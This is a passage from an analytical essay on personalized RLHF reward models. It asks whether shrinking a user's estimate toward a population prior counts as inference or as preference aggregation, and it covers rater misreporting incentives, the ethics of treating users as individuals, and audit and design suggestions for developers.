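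The risk is greater when a company invents a target to fit a particular user. For example, it might read someone's first three answers, write several personas that seem compatible with them, and pick one to fill in the rest of that person's tastes. If the personas come only from those three answers, they repeat anything accidental in the answers. Clusters learned from many other people, by contrast, contain real evidence about which tastes go together. A company could check whether a persona adds such evidence by holding back some of the user's answers when choosing it, then testing whether shrinking toward the persona predicts the held-back answers better than the user's other answers do alone.

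## Whether learning from other people amounts to aggregating their preferences

A simple test can show whether other people affect what a personalized model does for one user. The tester keeps that user's answers the same, changes everyone else's, retrains the model and checks whether the user gets different responses.

The earlier user's four answers average −0.5, which favors brief replies, and the own-data weight ω is 0.5. When the population mean is +1, the estimate is +0.25 and the user gets detailed replies. If other people's tastes averaged 0 instead, the same four answers would give an estimate of −0.25 and lead to brief replies. The estimate also depends on how much other people differ from one another. With the mean at +1 but the spread τ² at 4 instead of 1, ω rises to 0.8 and the estimate is −0.2, so the user gets brief replies.

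Other people's tastes together make up half of this user's estimate, but each person has little effect on it. If one of 10,000 people changes in taste by 1 point, the estimate shifts by about 0.00005 points. Large elections are similar, since the votes together decide the result even though a single vote hardly ever changes it.

Almost any model that learns a prior from limited data will show this influence, but the test doesn't establish what kind of influence it is. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from other patients' records would also give a different answer if those records were different, but that doesn't give the other patients a vote. The influence is evidential if other people's preferences matter only as information about what this user wants, and normative if the system gives them weight regardless of what they reveal about the user.

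A second test helps separate the two. Suppose the company learned the user's true preferences exactly. Evidential influence would disappear because there would be nothing left to infer, so any remaining influence would need another explanation.

### The case that it is only inference

A personalized reward model predicts whether a particular user will prefer response A to response B. The prediction is correct if it matches that user's choice, even if everyone else would choose differently. The simple shrinkage formula passes the second test because ω is 1 when the answers contain no noise, so the population mean drops out. In an election, by contrast, a voter in the minority loses even when everybody knows exactly what that voter wants.

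Learning from other people's preferences also differs from majority rule, under which support for an option never counts against it. If Ben usually likes what Anna dislikes, a model that allows negative weights can treat Ben's approval of a response as evidence that Anna will reject it.

Personalization also doesn't force one outcome on everybody. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) compare the situation to a group choosing a restaurant. If they disagree strongly, they can split up and go to different ones. The researchers warn that splitting can divide people unnecessarily and may be impractical when a government wants one system for all its citizens. A chatbot's tone, however, rarely has to be the same for everyone.

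Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat personalization and preference aggregation as separate problems. To build one model for everybody, a developer must choose a rule for combining people's rewards. Their family of rules ranges from using the reward of the least satisfied person, through the average, to using the reward of the most satisfied. Their personalized method uses no such rule because each person gets their own reward model.

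### Would people agree to pooling in advance?

Suppose people had to choose an estimation method before knowing whether their tastes were typical. After four answers, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the average of a person's own answers has an expected squared error of 1. The shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of 0.5, averaged over all the people one might turn out to be. Even someone who cared only about the accuracy of their own estimate would therefore choose shrinkage.

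Morris and Lysy give this argument a formal basis. Their question about how to weigh errors at different hospitals arises when each hospital's true quality is fixed. If quality is instead drawn from a common distribution, and errors are averaged over that distribution, shrinkage can lower the expected error for every hospital at once, so there is no need to agree on weights.

Real people, however, know something about their own tastes. In this example, shrinkage raises the expected squared error for anyone more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, which is 8% of people if tastes follow a normal distribution. Someone who already knows they are in this 8% has no selfish reason to agree. A defender can reply that a fair agreement should ignore such knowledge, just as card players settle the rules before they see their hands.

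That reply is more convincing if different people lose on different tastes. With 20 unrelated tastes, about 82% of people would be among the losing 8% on at least one, and nearly everyone would gain on most of the others. If the same people were unusual on all 20, all the losses would fall on them. Research on "grey sheep" in recommender systems suggests that some people fit badly with every group.

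The agreement could also include protections. People who worried that they might turn out to be unusual would have good reason to insist on a cap on shrinkage, like the caps tried on the baseball data.

The argument shows at most that the trade is fair, not that there is no trade, and it applies only to the pull of the prior.

### The case that it is aggregation

A reward model learns much more than a mean and a spread from other people. It also learns the components that turn text into scores, usually by minimizing a loss summed over everyone's answers.

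Park and colleagues derive a limit on how far each user's results can fall short of the best possible. The limit has two main parts, one that shrinks as everybody's data accumulate and one that shrinks only with the user's own answers. Other people's data therefore help in this analysis, which assumes that the shared components can express every user's true reward and that users' weights are spread fairly evenly across the components. If only 1% of people have a taste that needs its own component, the second assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

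Without these assumptions, adding a component for some users can mean leaving out one for others. Suppose a company can add only one more. A component for humor would lower the prediction loss by 0.1 for 10% of users, and one for religious language would lower it by 0.5 for 1%. Averaged over all users, the reductions are 0.01 and 0.005, so a company minimizing the summed loss would choose humor. A company that gave priority to the largest individual benefit would choose religious language. The company would face this choice even if it knew every user's tastes perfectly, so the influence users have on each other here isn't evidential.

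Shared parameters can create conflicts too. Each preference pair pushes the model to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Halpern and colleagues explain that in models with one score per response for everybody, the same parameters determine every gap between scores, so fitting the dominant kinds of comparison can put another pair in the wrong order. Personal weights leave more room to correct such mistakes, but only as far as the shared components allow.

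The connection with pooling is easier to see in Park and colleagues' second personalized method, which sorts users into clusters and gives each cluster one reward model. It chooses the clusters that give the best total fit across all users. With one cluster, this is a pooled model, and with as many clusters as users, everyone has a separate model. Any number in between pools the people within each cluster, so the earlier result about Borda counts applies there. Park and colleagues tried two clusters on five people who had rated Reddit summaries, so at least three of the five had to share a model.

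People who answer more often also get more influence than inference can justify. A statistician estimating the population mean would give someone with 100 answers more weight than someone with one answer, but not 100 times more, because all 100 answers describe the same person. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the best weight for a person with n answers is proportional to 1/(1 + 4/n). That is 0.2 for one answer and 0.96 for 100, a ratio of 4.8, whereas a loss that adds up answers uses a ratio of 100.

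Park and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using 5,373 comparisons from each of their five raters. Conitzer and colleagues note that voting rules normally weight all voters equally, but they accept that AI developers might sometimes have reasons to weight some raters more heavily, for example if those raters have more experience. Using a chatbot more often is not obviously a reason to give someone more weight.

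The choice of loss raises the same problem. One reward model might be 75% accurate for every user, while another is 85% accurate for four-fifths of users and 35% accurate for the rest. Both average 75%, and no amount of preference data can show which is better.

Someone who sees all this as inference could answer that limited capacity is a normal engineering constraint, and that a dictionary can leave out rare words without anyone voting on them. But the dictionary's editors have still decided which readers to serve first, and a company that chooses components by their average benefit has made the same kind of decision.

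### Which influences fade

Evidential influence should fade as a user gives more answers. The table applies this standard to the main ways other people's preferences affect a user.

| Influence | Fades with the user's own answers? | What else would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Population or group mean | Yes, if ω follows the formula | Better questions, a cap on shrinkage |
| Fixed ω | No | Letting ω depend on the data |
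| Posterior collapse | No | Retraining with a different method |
| Choice of components | No | More varied raters, more components |
| Competition for shared parameters | Not reliably | More capacity, different weights in the loss |
| Reference model learned from other people | No | A weaker penalty for moving away from it |
| Range of responses on offer | No | More varied responses |

The pull toward the mean is the strongest support for the inference view, but it may fade too slowly for the fading to matter. If each of the median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons counted as one answer in the formula, ω, the weight on the participant's own answers, would be 0.83 with a spread of 1 but only 0.19 with a spread of 0.05. With the smaller spread, most users would stop answering long before their own data dominated the estimate.

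A population prior is best understood as evidence about a user's preferences if it describes the population accurately and the user's own answers can override it. Choosing what the model's shared components can represent, however, does aggregate people's preferences, even though each user receives a separate score.

### Reasons to misreport

Shrinkage can give users a reason to exaggerate their preferences, much as elections can give voters a reason to vote strategically, even though honesty might seem the best policy with a reward model meant only to learn what a user wants. A user with a true preference of −0.5, facing a population mean of +1 and an ω of 0.5, must give answers that average −2 to get an estimate of −0.5. In practice, this would mean choosing the brief response even in the few cases where the detailed one was better.

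Conitzer and colleagues describe the same tactic in a group. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10, and two others give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 brings it down to 4, closer to what the first rater wants. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating would achieve nothing.

Exaggeration alone doesn't prove that a system aggregates preferences. A patient may overstate a symptom because the doctor seems to rely too much on what is usual, but the doctor is still making an inference. The user in the example knows something that the model treats as uncertain. If the user could credibly say "I am sure about this", they would have much less reason to exaggerate.

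If raters have a reason to misreport their preferences to change what other people get, that is better evidence of aggregation. In an example from Park and colleagues, one rater favors response A by 60% to 40%, and all the others favor B by 80% to 20%. The system takes the lowest support that anyone gives each response and rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, A gets 33%. By claiming 87% support for A, the first rater can raise that to 60%, which matches their true preference.

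*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that two existing methods for diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, can be manipulated. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can leave total welfare near zero under the other method when a much better result was possible. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the harm their reports do to others, so that each rater does best by reporting honestly. Both papers study this problem in systems that combine everyone's preferences into one result.

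Personalization weakens the motive to manipulate the population prior, because most users don't care how long a stranger's replies are. A political campaign or an advertiser would still have a motive. One false account would barely move the population mean, but thousands might move it noticeably. This would affect new users most, because their estimates depend entirely on the prior. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on voting rules under which nobody can gain by using several accounts.

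### Aggregating estimates that are already blended

Conitzer and colleagues suggest first predicting how each person would rate a response, then combining the predictions by an openly chosen rule. This would make aggregation a deliberate step instead of a side effect of training. But if the individual predictions are shrunk toward the population average, they already reflect other people's preferences before the rule is applied.

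Suppose 90% of people have a preference of +1 for detail and 10% have a preference of −0.5, so the mean is 0.85. With ω at 0.5, the expected estimates are about +0.93 for the majority and +0.18 for the minority. Their average is still 0.85, so a rule based on averages gives the same result as it would with the true preferences. But a rule meant to protect people who dislike the outcome would protect nobody, because everyone now appears to prefer detail.

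A developer who uses such a rule should apply it to the full range of preferences each person might plausibly have, because a single best guess hides the possibility that someone strongly disagrees.

### Treating people as individuals

Even if the prior is only evidence, a user may have grounds to object to it. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons. These employers are not aggregating anyone's preferences, and their statistics may be correct, but their hesitation still seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. A common explanation is that the employer has failed to treat her as an individual.

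Some philosophers doubt that people have any general duty to treat others as individuals. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, cites Richard Arneson and Frederick Schauer, who question whether relying on sound statistics about groups is wrong in itself. Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who expects someone in a uniform to help. The child judges a stranger by group membership and does nothing wrong.

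Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Beeghly quotes, does not imply that the child is at fault. To treat someone as an individual is to use "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". Shrinkage can meet this standard, and a model that does not use population data might fail it, since those data are relevant. Posterior collapse fails it because the model does not use answers that it has. A company might also fail it by not asking a question that takes little effort to ask, though Beeghly points out that whether information is reasonably available depends on how hard it is to get.

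Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that people may generalize but bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. According to Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, he objects that Lippert-Rasmussen reduces a particular kind of mistreatment to a general failure to use evidence carefully. In Beeghly's account of Eidelson's view, people should give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has used their autonomy to shape their life, and should not judge someone's choices in a way that disparages the person's ability to choose.

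This view requires more of a reward model, which must give a user's deliberate decision more weight than a click. Suppose a user writes that they always want short replies. If the model treats that sentence as one more noisy answer, it might still predict that they prefer detail. That could be a reasonable prediction across all users who write such things, but it doesn't give this user's decision the extra weight.

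Shrinkage also treats unusual answers as partly the result of mistakes. This is a claim about probabilities and need not disparage anyone, but it is harder to defend if the user cannot correct it. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that adjusting people's feedback for known quirks of human judgment might remove real information, and that someone could misuse the adjustment to discard inconvenient feedback.

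Relying only on a user's own data doesn't fully solve the problem. Munch and Knudsen quote David Wasserman's remark that such predictions can ignore a person's capacity to diverge "from his associates or from his past". A model with an ω of 1 still predicts what someone wants today from what they chose before.

The line between personal and statistical evidence is also unclear. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie", which suggests that the two are a couple only because people usually reserve such words for a partner. Similarly, a reward model interprets a user's choices through patterns it has learned from other people.

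Munch and Knudsen propose that treating people as individuals means treating them as agents. Judging someone only by a social category, without evidence of that person's beliefs, desires or intentions, fails to do this. By that standard, a demographic prior is most objectionable before the user has answered anything. A wrong guess also matters more when it could insult the user, as with religion, than when it is only a nuisance, as with reply length.

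### What each view asks of a designer

A designer who says the prior is only evidence should show that it works as evidence for unusual users too. Average accuracy can hide failures like those in the PAFO simulations, so the company could report accuracy by support rate instead. To estimate the rate for one user, it could ask 20 random people to judge each of ten pairs the user had answered. The estimate for those pairs would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

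The company could also use the first test as an audit, by retraining on a different mix of other people and counting how many users got different responses. If users with 100 answers were affected as often as users with five, other people's influence would not be fading as it should when a user gives more answers.

If training also aggregates preferences, the designer has to justify how those preferences are weighted. The loss could count every answer equally, count every person equally, or give extra weight to the people the model serves worst. Training a version with each weighting would show how many users the choice affects. If it affects many, the company should explain who made the choice and why.

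Respect for individuals calls for letting users override the prior, such as through an editable profile or a lasting instruction. The system would follow those settings or instructions within its fixed safety limits instead of averaging them with other evidence.

The company has to make some of these choices before it collects any data. Under the error bound of Barreto and colleagues, it is best to take one answer each from as many people as possible. But Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A company with such data could not apply a rule that favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to show which types of preference exist and how common each one is.
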